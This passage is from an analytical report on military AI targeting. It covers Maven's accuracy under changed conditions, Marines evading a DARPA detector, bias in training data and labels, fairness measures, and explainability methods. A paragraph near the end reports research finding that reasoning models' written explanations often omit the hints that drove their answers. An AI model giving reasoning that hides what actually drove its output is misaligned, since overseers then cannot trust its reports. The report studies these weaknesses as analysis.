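Project Maven, the American decision-support system, had its first field trial in the Middle East in late 2017, using video from a small drone. UAS Vision reported that Maven correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% of the time after just over a week and several software updates.

In 2024 Bloomberg published a comparison of Maven with human analysts. According to York (2024), in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent summary of press reports, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary, gives the 84% and 60% figures for objects in general, not tanks, and adds that the training data consisted largely of desert scenes.

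Neither summary gives the soldiers' result in snow, which was probably also below 84%, so it is unclear whether Maven, whose score halved, fell further behind them. The summaries also leave out false alarms, so the figures don't measure how often the soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about Maven in 2026, has since described similar drops elsewhere. She told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models could not recognise objects in snow or pick out tanks that had lost their turrets, so they were no use for judging which tanks were already destroyed. The scores began to recover after the team gathered new images, including satellite pictures of Russian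 tanks, and contractors retrained the models, but this took time that an army may not have at the start of a war.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that Maven is now in use in every US combatant command and in operations against Iran. The programme has also collected many images of Chinese ships, and its models have recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration. Spray on the lens of a drone boat could still interrupt tracking. Manson said that accuracy at sea was not where anyone would want it to be but gave no current figure in either interview, so the older percentages should not be treated as Maven's present performance.

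### Deliberate deception

An enemy can also change conditions on purpose. Camouflage hides lawful targets, decoys attract attacks, and altering an object's appearance can make it resemble something else. Armies used all of these against human observers long before machine learning. But a disguise used against an autonomous weapon only has to fool the recognition model, so it can work even if any person could see through it.

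A group of US Marines demonstrated this with a robot from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, as defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle while eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a tree. The robot detected none of them. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* adds that the Marines needed only a day to work out how to beat it.

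Eight approaches are a small sample but still informative. If the robot had a 31% chance of detecting each Marine, it would have missed all eight only about 5% of the time, so its chance against these tricks was probably lower. This calculation treats the approaches as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence because some Marines worked in pairs. The story also concerns only one prototype and does not show how well current detectors would do. Engineers could have retrained the model on somersaulting Marines, but the Marines could then have tried a different trick.

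Similar errors occur without deception. Popular Science describes an October 2020 demonstration by a military sensor company whose software was supposed to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

Once an enemy has had time to learn where a weapon fails most, the weapon's worst test result matters more than its average, because the enemy will seek out those conditions. Deception can also increase the danger to civilians. If an enemy disguises its military lorries as civilian ones, the attacker may lower the threshold for identifying a target or retrain the model to catch the disguised lorries. Either change is likely to make the weapon mistake more real civilian lorries for military ones.

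### Do larger models and more varied data solve the problem?

Developers can reply that these failures come from small models and narrow training data, and that both are improving. The radar results partly support them. Liu and colleagues compared HiViT, a general image recognition network, with SARATR-X, a network of the same design that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. SARATR-X scored higher than HiViT in familiar conditions (96.4% against 86.8%) and after a change of frequency band (89.2% against 70.7%), but in new scenes both scored poorly (19.5% against 15.8%).

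Shaya found that the extra radar training increased the reliance on background. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt, a network first trained on photographs, although the two were almost equally accurate on complete images. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 6 points lower than ConvNeXt. Liu and colleagues had found it 3 points better, so the ranking seems to depend on details of the training. In both studies, however, the two networks failed on more than three-quarters of the images.

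Both networks are small by current standards, and much larger ones may well do better. Gwern cites research in which very large image models transferred to new collections better than smaller ones. However, in Shaya's early tests, two models trained on images paired with text did much worse on MSTAR than networks trained for the task. A small drone may also lack the computing power to run the largest models.

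More varied data help when they include the new conditions, as Maven's recovery in Ukraine shows, but variety alone may not be enough. In Shaya's experiment, the network averaged 57.9% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle when all its training images came from one angle, and 56.3% when the same number of images were spread over three. More angles might help if each had many more images, but Shaya did not test this.

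Filling only some of the gaps in training data can make recognition worse. Shaya trained a network on 30 types of vehicle at both a shallow and a steep angle, and on another ten types at the shallow angle only. At the steep angle, it recognised those ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 types had steep training images. It labelled 89.5% of the steep images of the ten types as one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the steep angle with those 30. It recognised the 30 types 68.6% of the time at that angle, so a tester who tried only those types would have thought it fairly competent there. A force that has many overhead images of its own vehicles, but few of the enemy's, could have the same problem.

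Shaya calls these errors confident but reports only accuracy, not confidence scores. The Air Force test has figures for both, but they come from one general's spoken account of an older program. The evidence that accuracy falls in new conditions is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how confident the newest models are when they are wrong. Larger models may give lower confidence scores to unfamiliar images. To check this in a new theatre of war, a force would need labelled images from that theatre, and it may have very few at the start of a war.

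## Hidden bias: systematic error from data, labels and design

A recognition model can do well on average in a new place and still make most of its mistakes about one kind of vehicle, one district or one group of people. Unlike random errors, which would spread fairly evenly over everyone the weapon observes, biased errors keep affecting the same people for as long as the weapon is in use.

### Three meanings of "bias"

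In statistics, bias is the average difference between an estimate and the true value. If a drone's software reports an average of 110 vehicles when 100 are present, its bias is +10, however much individual counts vary. Bias in this sense can be harmless or even useful. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of a self-driving car trained on data from London, which will drive best in London. SIPRI's longer report of August 2025, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, gives a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank as an example of desirable bias.

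States that raise the subject of bias at the UN usually mean unfair treatment of social groups, and SIPRI uses the word in that sense. Such unfairness can occur without statistical bias. Chandler (2021), in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that a sample can match the population exactly and still reflect that population's inequality between men and women.

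Automation bias is users' tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. All three would occur together in the earlier example of the farmers' pickups if an analyst trusted the false alarms that the skewed training images caused.

### Two districts with one average

Suppose that two districts each have 10,000 civilian vehicles on the road and that a model wrongly flags 2% of them on average. If the rate is 0.5% in the first district and 3.5% in the second, the model wrongly flags 50 vehicles in the first and 350 in the second, a sevenfold difference that the average does not show.

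As with clear air and fog, the average depends on the mix in the test. If 90% of the civilian vehicles come from the first district, the average falls to 0.8%, but drivers in the second district are in as much danger as before.

The difference also affects how far the attacker can trust an alarm. If 2% of the vehicles in each district are lawful targets and the model finds 95% of them, about 80% of its alarms are correct in the first district and 36% in the second. A crew that learned to trust alarms in the first district would be wrong to trust most alarms in the second.

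### How bias gets into a system

The first source of bias is the choice of images. Many vision models have learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images. Chandler cites research finding that over half of these images came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and less than 3% from China and India. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) found that two other large collections also had too few images from Africa and much of Asia. One reason is that the collectors searched the internet in English, and the same search in Hindi brings up different pictures.

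According to *X-World* (2021), large vision datasets contained nobody with a disability. Researchers have since begun to fill this gap. For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers. An older collection of over 17,000 images covered only indoor places such as hospitals, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025). The gap is more serious in war, because the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to 30% during a conflict, according to figures cited by SIPRI.

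Labels can also introduce bias, because the people who write them rely on what they know. Chandler gives the example of models trained on ImageNet that labelled a white woman in a white wedding dress "bride" and a North Indian woman in a wedding sari "performance art". Some labels depend on how a category is defined. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes a collection of household photographs in which a straw mat is labelled "bed" because someone sleeps on it. Labellers of drone video would face a similar choice over whether a pickup with a metal frame on the back is a weapon carrier or a farm vehicle. If the same team labels the training and test data, its mistakes will be in both, and the model will score well for repeating them.

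Developers also use proxies, which are measurable signs of something they cannot measure directly. No camera can detect membership of an armed group, so a developer may use age, sex, dress, a long object in someone's hands or a record of phone contacts. Each of these also fits some civilians. A doctor may have fighters among their phone contacts. SIPRI's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the examples of men who carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate, and of prepaid phones, which may be common among migrant workers.

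Suppose that 60% of fighters in a region use prepaid phones, as do 10% of settled civilians and 50% of migrant workers. A rule that flags prepaid phone users would then wrongly flag migrant workers five times as often as settled civilians, even if the software had no data on nationality or migrant status. Adding a second sign, such as travelling in groups, would help less if migrant workers also travel to work in groups.

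Even a single threshold can have unequal effects. Suppose the scores of civilian vehicles follow a bell curve with the same spread in both districts, but average higher in the second, where the local lorries look more like military ones. One threshold can then produce both the 0.5% and the 3.5% rates. If the operator raises it by half a standard deviation, the rates fall to about 0.1% and 1.0%. Civilians in both districts are much safer, but the difference between the rates grows from sevenfold to tenfold. Judging the threshold by that ratio alone would therefore favour the lower, more dangerous setting.

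Finally, earlier operations affect later data. Blanchard and Bruun note that even an accurate record of past targets is skewed if armed forces watched some places more than others. For example, if two districts each contain ten hidden rocket launchers and drones spend 80% of their flying time over the first, they might find eight launchers there and only two in the second. Planners who then divide the flying time according to these finds will assign 80% of it to the first district again and never learn that both districts had the same number of launchers.

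Mistaken strikes can have a worse effect because they can add wrongly labelled images to the training data. The model in the first worked example raised 48 alarms, of which 29 were false. Suppose a force attacks all 48 vehicles, records each one as an enemy vehicle because nobody inspects the wrecks, and uses the images for retraining. About 60% of the new "targets" in the training data will then be civilian vehicles.

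### What SIPRI and UNIDIR studied

Neither institute measured bias in a working weapon. SIPRI's 2025 report draws on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It describes two ways bias could harm civilians: the software may mistake them for lawful targets, or it may fail to detect them near a target, so the attacker underestimates the harm.

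One of the workshop's cases was a loitering munition that attacks people but spares anyone with their arms above their head. Several participants objected that gestures of surrender differ between cultures. Surrender is also rare, so a dataset will probably contain few examples of it. The case is useful evidence of what could go wrong, but not of how often it does.

UNIDIR (2024) cites a review of 133 AI systems from many sectors, in which 44% showed gender bias and 26% showed both gender and racial bias. Its factsheet doesn't report how large the errors were or how the reviewers chose the systems, so these percentages are weak evidence of how likely a weapon is to be biased. Chandler's study acknowledges that research on military systems is scarce and applies findings from civilian ones. In a later article, Chandler argues that the shortage of research is no excuse for ignoring the risk.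 This is a fair reason to test weapons for bias, but not evidence of what the tests would find.

UNIDIR's *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that data problems more generally will inevitably cause failures in autonomous systems that cannot be anticipated. Bias is a partial exception, since a developer who knows that the training data contain no wheelchairs can predict where some of the errors will occur.

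### Tests of person detectors

The best figures on bias in detecting people come from research on self-driving cars. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images and labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and sex. For skin tone, they used existing labels from one of their four datasets. The table gives the share of pedestrians that the detectors missed, on average and for Cascade R-CNN, which missed the fewest adults.

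| Pedestrians | Average of eight detectors | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 5.1% |
| Children | 43.9% | 26.6% |
| Men | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| Women | 21.5% | 4.2% |
| Men at night | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| Women at night | 36.6% | 5.9% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% | 3.0% |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. The average differences by sex and skin tone were not statistically significant, but at night six detectors missed significantly more women than men. Three detectors missed significantly more light-skinned people than dark-skinned people, the reverse of what many discussions of bias suggest. A developer therefore has to measure these differences rather than assume their direction.

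More accurate detectors did not have more equal miss rates for children and adults. PRNet, the least accurate, missed 61% of children and 45% of adults. Cascade R-CNN missed a much smaller share of children, but its miss rate for children was about five times its rate for adults.

In an older test, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), 27 of 33 methods, including the 24 most accurate, also missed children more often than adults. Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that children take up less of the image. Adults also look small from a high-flying drone, so the difference between missed children and missed adults could be larger or smaller there.

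Detection also depends on which parts of the body are visible. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), another test of eight pedestrian detectors, hiding the lower body reduced detection 1.73 times as much as hiding the upper body. People behind low walls, and perhaps some wheelchair users, might therefore be at greater risk. Evidence on disability is thin. *Disability Representations* (2024) cites research in which leading detectors detected disabled people less often, but gives no figures.

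The effect of failing to detect a person depends on the weapon's task. A child missed by software that looks for civilians near a target is in danger, but a weapon that attacks the people it detects will not target a child it misses. For the second kind of weapon, it matters more directly how often the software labels a civilian as a fighter, which none of these tests examined. Li and colleagues could not even compare how often the detectors mistook other things for people of each group, because their labels left out many of the pedestrians in the images.

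### Tests by region

DeVries and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems, five of them commercial, on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The systems date from 2019, and everyone who judged their answers lived in the United States, though the researchers thought this had little effect.

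Newer models still have regional gaps. *CultureVLM* (2025) tested LLaMA-3.2-Vision, a model that handles images and text, on questions about cultural images. The model answered 74.6% of the questions correctly for African images and 80.9% for American ones. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested four models on naming the city in a photograph. Average accuracy was 56.5% for a group of mainly Western countries and 37.4% for Africa. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites another test with a gap of up to 42% between the best and worst regions. These results show uneven knowledge of the world, but they can't be read as error rates for targeting because naming a city is a different task from recognising a vehicle.

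Satellite images are closer to what a military sensor records. *FairRSFM* (Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) compared models across types of landscape, such as forest, grassland and desert. One model scored 91.0 out of 100 overall at recognising land cover, on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, but 83.7 in its worst type of landscape. In crop mapping, a harder task scored on a different measure, the same model scored 27.3 overall but 18.5 in dry regions. As with the pedestrian detectors, a more accurate model may have larger gaps. In *GeoBS* (2025), a satellite model called CROMA was almost always more accurate than another, SatMAE, but had a much stronger geographic bias.

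Together, these civilian tests make it likely that a military model would also have unequal error rates unless its developers had worked to prevent them, but they cannot show which groups would be worse off or by how much.

### Measuring errors group by group

The basic method is to divide the test data into groups and calculate the errors for each. Testers can then report the worst group's result beside the average, along with the number of cases in each group. They should count false positives and missed targets separately, since a system can make few errors of one kind and many of the other within the same group.

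The smallest groups give the least certain results. If a test includes only 30 civilian vehicles from the second district, there is about a one-in-three chance that the model flags none of them. Similarly, a weapon that often fails in fog can pass a handful of foggy trials. Li and colleagues had labels for 19,524 adults but only 591 children, 68 of them in their main night-time dataset. With 68 children, a measured miss rate of 60% has a margin of error of nearly 12 percentage points.

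Requiring proof for every group quickly becomes impractical. The zero-failure rule requires 2,995 trials without a failure, so 20 groups would need almost 60,000, and combining age, sex, dress and region produces far more than 20 groups. Testers can merge small groups, as Hossain and colleagues did when they reduced 14 types of landscape to six, but a merged group's average may hide differences within it.

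Many attributes are also missing from the data. A street image may show roughly how old someone is, but usually not their religion, language or disability. Testers who want to check for unequal treatment of a minority need to know who belongs to it. Bruun and Bo warn that collecting such detail about a local population can increase surveillance and reduce privacy. The information could also help an armed force deliberately target the minority.

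### Fairness measures that conflict

Even with perfect data, testers would have to decide which errors to equalise, because equal error rates can seem fair and still leave alarms less reliable in one place than another. Suppose a model finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles in each of two districts, but lawful targets make up 2% of vehicles in the first and 20% in the second. By the earlier formula, 49% of alarms are correct in the first district and 92% in the second.

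For 92% of its alarms in the first district to be correct while it still finds 95% of the targets, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.16% of civilian vehicles there. Civilians in the second district would then be about twelve times as likely to trigger a false alarm as those in the first. The two districts can have the same detection rate, the same false-positive rate and the same share of correct alarms only if they have the same share of targets or the model raises no false alarms. DeVries and colleagues mention several proofs that common definitions of fairness are incompatible in this way.

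The false-positive rate seems the better measure to equalise for protecting civilians, because it measures the risk that a civilian driving past will be wrongly flagged. Equal rates are not enough, however. In the original example, a developer could equalise the rates by raising the first district's from 0.5% to 3.5%. The model would then wrongly flag 700 civilian vehicles instead of 400, and nobody would be safer. A limit on the rate in the worst district would prevent this.

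### Documentation and rebalancing

Dataset documentation records where the images came from, who labelled them and which groups or places they include. The experts SIPRI consulted wanted operators to have this information and to know how the system was trained and how it performed in tests. A commander who learned that no training images came from a region could decide not to use the weapon there. But companies often treat their data as trade secrets, and many military systems build on general models that other firms trained. Some government representatives said they would never buy a system without access to its training data, though SIPRI found it unclear how many states agree.

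Developers can try to correct the model by rebalancing its training data, either by collecting more images of a neglected group or by giving the group's existing images more weight. If one group supplies 90% of the images and another 10%, weighting each image by the inverse of its group's share makes an error on an image from the smaller group count nine times as much in training. Reweighting adds no new information, however. If the data include only fifty pictures of wheelchair users, the model may simply memorise them.

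Hossain and colleagues tried three methods of this kind, including one that removes differences between landscapes from the model's internal numbers. On one task that method raised the worst group's score from 46.1 to 50.3, but the benefits varied with the model and the task, and some came with a lower average score. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, further training on pedestrian images reduced most of the gaps. New data can also make a model worse. In Shaya's radar experiment, adding steep views of some vehicles made the others harder to recognise from that angle. Developers therefore need to retest every group after each correction, including the groups it was not meant to help.

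### Weapons that attack objects

Many autonomous weapons attack missiles, radars or ships and do not need to judge anyone's age, sex or dress. Bias against social groups is a minor concern for a ship's defensive gun at sea. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and, partly for this reason, to let them attack only objects that are military by nature.

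But objects differ between communities too. The two-district example involves only vehicles, but SIPRI's workshop also considered munitions that recognise weapons stores and temporary command centres by their shape, layout or building materials. Regional building styles could cause errors in either type, and software looking for a command centre might mistake a religious gathering for military activity. The objection is therefore strong for a radar or a missile in flight, but much weaker for lorries and buildings that civilians also use.

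### Biased soldiers and biased models

Soldiers are biased too. Blanchard and Bruun note that researchers have long studied bias in targeting, including the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. If a model had only to outperform people, the standard described earlier, it would only have to make this mistake less often than they do. In the city-naming research, the best model named the right city for 64% of a sample of 100 photographs, while human participants did so for under 2%. A model can be much less accurate in some regions than in others and still do far better than people, at least at that task.

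Reaching Critical Will's *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI* replies that the promised benefits of military AI are assertions without evidence, while its harms are well known from many sectors. The claim about benefits is hard to dispute for bias in targeting, where no published data compare soldiers with a weapon. The claim about harms relies on civilian systems, so it doesn't settle the comparison either. Bruun and Bo add that software works faster and on a larger scale, which leaves people less time to notice a pattern of errors.

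A model's bias is easier to measure than a soldier's. Testers can run the same 10,000 images through a model as often as they like, or edit a picture so that a man holds a spade instead of a rifle and check whether the label changes. Soldiers remember earlier pictures and may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. The advantage holds only if the testers have images of the people and vehicles the weapon will encounter and record the groups they belong to. Armed forces also have a reason to keep the results secret, because an enemy who knew which vehicles a model tends to miss would use those vehicles.

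## Explainability: what can be known about why a system chose a target

Counting errors by group can show that a model repeatedly mistakes one kind of civilian vehicle for a military one, but not what in the images causes the mistake. Suppose a drone's recognition model labels a farm lorry carrying long irrigation pipes as a "missile launcher", with a score of 0.91. An autonomous weapon authorised to attack launchers in that area, with a threshold of 0.8, would attack the lorry. The pipes are the most obvious explanation, but the model may have responded to the number of axles or to the muddy track, and each cause would need a different remedy.

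### Explainability and related terms

Explainability depends on who needs the explanation. An engineer may be able to use a chart of a network's internal activity that would mean nothing to an infantry officer. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* defines explainability as a system's ability to provide a rationale for its decision. That definition is rather narrow, because engineers can also work out an explanation from outside the system. The system's own rationale may also be wrong.

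Interpretability is how well a person can follow the way a model reaches its output. A person can follow a written rule about a target's speed, but not the calculations inside a large neural network. A separate program can still produce an explanation of the network's output, but that explanation may not match how the network reached it.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the data, software version and steps behind an output. With a complete log, investigators could run the same model on the same image of the lorry and get 0.91 again. They could print every multiplication in that run and still not know why the model treats this lorry as a launcher. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A log can show who switched the weapon on, but someone still has to judge whether that person was at fault.

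A system can also be predictable without being explainable. A crew may know that a seeker fails after sunset, and avoid using it then, without knowing why it fails. Conversely, engineers may fully explain an accident that nobody could have predicted.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity, the opposite of explainability. A system is opaque in practice if people lack the training or time to understand it, for example because developers replace each version within weeks. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, including its developers. They think nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. The claim about opacity in practice is easier to accept than the claim about opacity in principle, because engineers can inspect every number in a trained network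 and may eventually learn to explain what nobody understands now.

### Who needs an explanation

To fix an error, engineers need to know what caused it. If the pipes caused it, they should collect pictures of lorries carrying pipes, but those pictures may not help if the cause was the muddy track. The repair is urgent because every drone with the same model has the same fault.

Testers look for weaknesses that a good score can hide. In an example from Brookings, a computer vision system confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one for an airstrike, but that building also happens to contain enemy combatants. The operators count the strike as a success and may never learn of the fault. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results can justify using a system that may be reaching the right answers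 for the wrong reasons.

Commanders need to foresee what a weapon will do in a particular place. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and van Engers (2021) consider it unrealistic to expect commanders to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake. Developers should do that work earlier and pass on the weaknesses they find, along with simple restrictions. One restriction might bar the drone from hunting for launchers near farmland where lorries deliver pipes.

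Finding out what went wrong and who was responsible is especially hard when the weapon destroys itself in the attack. Kwik and van Engers add that opacity can protect the people involved, because they can claim they could not have foreseen the result. But investigators can sometimes establish intent without explaining the software's outputs. In *US v. Coscia*, a 2017 case about a trading algorithm that manipulated a market, the court relied heavily on testimony that the defendant had asked for a program that would do this. Such evidence would not exist if a model had learned the behaviour without anyone asking for it.

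### Explaining the wrong label

The simplest approach is to build a model that people can read. Suppose a scorecard gives a vehicle 3 points for long parallel tubes, 2 for four or more axles and 1 for a camouflage net, and labels anything with at least 4 points a launcher. The lorry has tubes and four axles, so it gets 5 points. Anyone can see that it would get only 2 without the tubes. But the system first has to find the tubes in the image, usually with a trained network, so part of it remains opaque.

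Attribution maps mark the parts of an image that affected the output. One way to make them is with gradients. If *S*(*x*) is the score for "missile launcher", the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ measures how much the score would change if pixel *i* became slightly brighter. For a model with only two pixels and the score

*S* = 5*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂,

the gradients are 5 and 0.1, so the score is fifty times as sensitive to the first pixel. In a real network, software works backwards from the score to calculate the gradient for every pixel and then displays the results as a heatmap.

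Gradients can miss a cue that has already had its full effect. Suppose the score rises in step with the amount of visible tube until that amount reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the amount in the image is 2, a small change makes no difference and the gradient is zero, although removing the tubes would reduce the score to zero. A method called integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real image:

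(*x* − *x*₀) × average gradient between *x*₀ and *x*.

Here the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest. The result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which correctly attributes the whole score to the tubes. Another method, GradCAM, calculates gradients for one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels, and it marks larger, blurrier regions.

Masking is easier to understand. Engineers cover one part of the image with a grey patch, run the model again and note how far the score falls. For the lorry, they might get these invented results:

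| Part covered | Score for "missile launcher" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.91 |
| Cab | 0.88 |
| Wheels | 0.83 |
| Muddy track | 0.62 |
| Pipes | 0.24 |

The pipes matter most, but covering the track also brings the score below the threshold of 0.8, which suggests that the model has learned a shortcut. The method has two weaknesses. A grey patch makes the image unlike anything in the training data, so the patch may cause some of the drop in score. And if either of two cues is enough for a high score, covering one at a time changes little, so both appear unimportant.

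A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the output, ideally the smallest such change. Engineers might replace the pipes in the picture with timber of the same length and find that the score barely moves, then halve the length and see it fall to 0.55. They could then predict that the model will also mistake lorries carrying logs or scaffolding for launchers. A computer search for the smallest change may be less helpful, because it can find a speckle that changes the label but is too faint for a person to notice.

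Engineers can also study the network's internal features. They record its activity over thousands of images and look for a unit, or a combination of units, that becomes active whenever long tubes appear. To check whether this feature affects the label, they switch it off and run the model again. If the lorry's score falls from 0.91 to 0.3, the feature was contributing to it. This method requires access to the network's internal numbers, which a manufacturer may refuse to give. A single unit may also respond to several unrelated things, and other features may contribute to the score.

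Each method suggests a cause for one error, and engineers then need to check that cause on other images. If the model wrongly flags 60 of 200 lorries with pipes but only 4 of 200 similar lorries without them, that is much better evidence of a general fault than a heatmap of one lorry.

### The randomisation experiment of 2018

An attribution heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made heatmaps for a trained network, then replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

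Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network they randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, even though the map no longer matched the original on which pixels raised the score and which lowered it. Someone who only looked at the pictures could easily have missed this difference.

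In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Some maps still highlighted the digit in a picture, as if the network had recognised it. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A map of this kind would outline the pipes on the farm lorry whether or not they had affected the label.

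*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified this result, finding that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. When the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. They still agreed that a map cannot help anyone debug a model it does not depend on.

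Researchers still use the test, but as a minimum standard. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method can pass the randomisation checks and still be uninformative for practical tasks. The paper describes a further check, in which testers start with a blurred image and restore the pixels that the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the score should rise quickly.

### Other ways explanations mislead

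Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the important pixels are, not how the model used them. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) recounts an example by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog look remarkably similar, though one marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Likewise, a bright patch over the lorry's pipes would fit both "missile launcher" and "lorry carrying pipes". An operator who already believes the label may take the patch as confirmation.

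Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, write that the explainability of object detection often degrades under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those the system was trained on. They give no figures, but if they are right, explanations become less dependable in unfamiliar places, where commanders have most reason to want them.

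Language models can explain their answers in words, so no one has to interpret a heatmap, but Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that the stated reasoning often omits what drove the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Newer models may have different rates. The recognition model in a small drone gives no written reasons, but a decision-support system might attach a fluent paragraph to each target it proposes. An analyst should treat that paragraph as a claim to check, because it may omit what led the system to propose the target.

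### Does foresight require explanations?

Advocates of requiring explainability often argue that commanders must foresee the effects of an attack, that they must therefore understand the weapon, and that understanding it requires explanations of its individual outputs. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, describes opacity as a barrier to a user's understanding, and therefore to predictability and accountability. Kwik and van Engers conclude that using fully opaque AI could violate international law, but they do not think commanders need an explanation of every output.

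Commanders must foresee a weapon's effects, because they cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians without estimating it, but they do not have to foresee every move. Nobody can list in advance the turns a drone will take in an unmapped tunnel. Wood points out that the same applies to soldiers, and that what matters is whether people can predict what the system will do in a given situation. For a weapon, that means knowing roughly how often it will attack the wrong thing, and in what circumstances.

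Understanding a weapon matters more for predicting its behaviour when the conditions of use differ from those of its tests. A commander whose weapon has completed thousands of clean trials in similar places can expect few errors without knowing how it works. Wood argues that for simpler weapons, such as anti-radiation missiles, soldiers need to know when the weapon works, not why. But a model that has learned to recognise the sand around a tank can score as well on a desert range as one that recognises the tank. Only someone who knew about this shortcut could predict that the model would fail in snow. Wood and Rebera add that users who do not know what mistakes an opaque weapon could make may be unable to set limits on its use to prevent them.

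The last step, from understanding to explanations of individual outputs, is the weakest. Engineers can explain why a model labelled a particular lorry a launcher only after it has done so, but the commander has to decide before launch. The commander needs general knowledge, for example that the model confuses long pipes with missiles. Engineers can get this knowledge by studying hundreds of individual explanations, but they can also get it without explaining any outputs. Shaya's radar experiment, for example, revealed a reliance on background by measuring accuracy with the vehicles hidden.

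Explanations of a system's output also leave out any factor the system did not process. The Future of Life Institute imagines an autonomous weapon that attacks a house it has mistaken for a sniper's nest, killing ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper when patrols passed. The weapon's software did not account for glare, so even a perfect explanation of its output would not mention it.

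The argument therefore supports a narrower requirement than the one usually drawn from it. Before anyone uses the weapon, somebody should find out which cues the model relies on and where they mislead, and tell the commander. American policy is compatible with this. As Wood (2026) notes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, it requires autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators", which need not mean explaining each output. Diplomats still dispute whether international rules should mention explainability.

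### The cost in accuracy

Requiring explainability may make a weapon less accurate. The Asser Institute (2024), summarising later work by Kwik and van Engers, explains that more transparent models are typically simpler and so predict less well. However, a less explainable weapon makes it harder to hold its users to account. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, favours giving up some performance for interpretability.

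The right choice depends on how often the weapon will work outside test conditions. Suppose an interpretable model wrongly flags 4% of civilian vehicles everywhere, while an opaque one wrongly flags 1% in conditions like those of the tests and 10% elsewhere. If a share *q* of the vehicles are in unfamiliar conditions, the opaque model's overall rate is

1% × (1 − *q*) + 10% × *q*,

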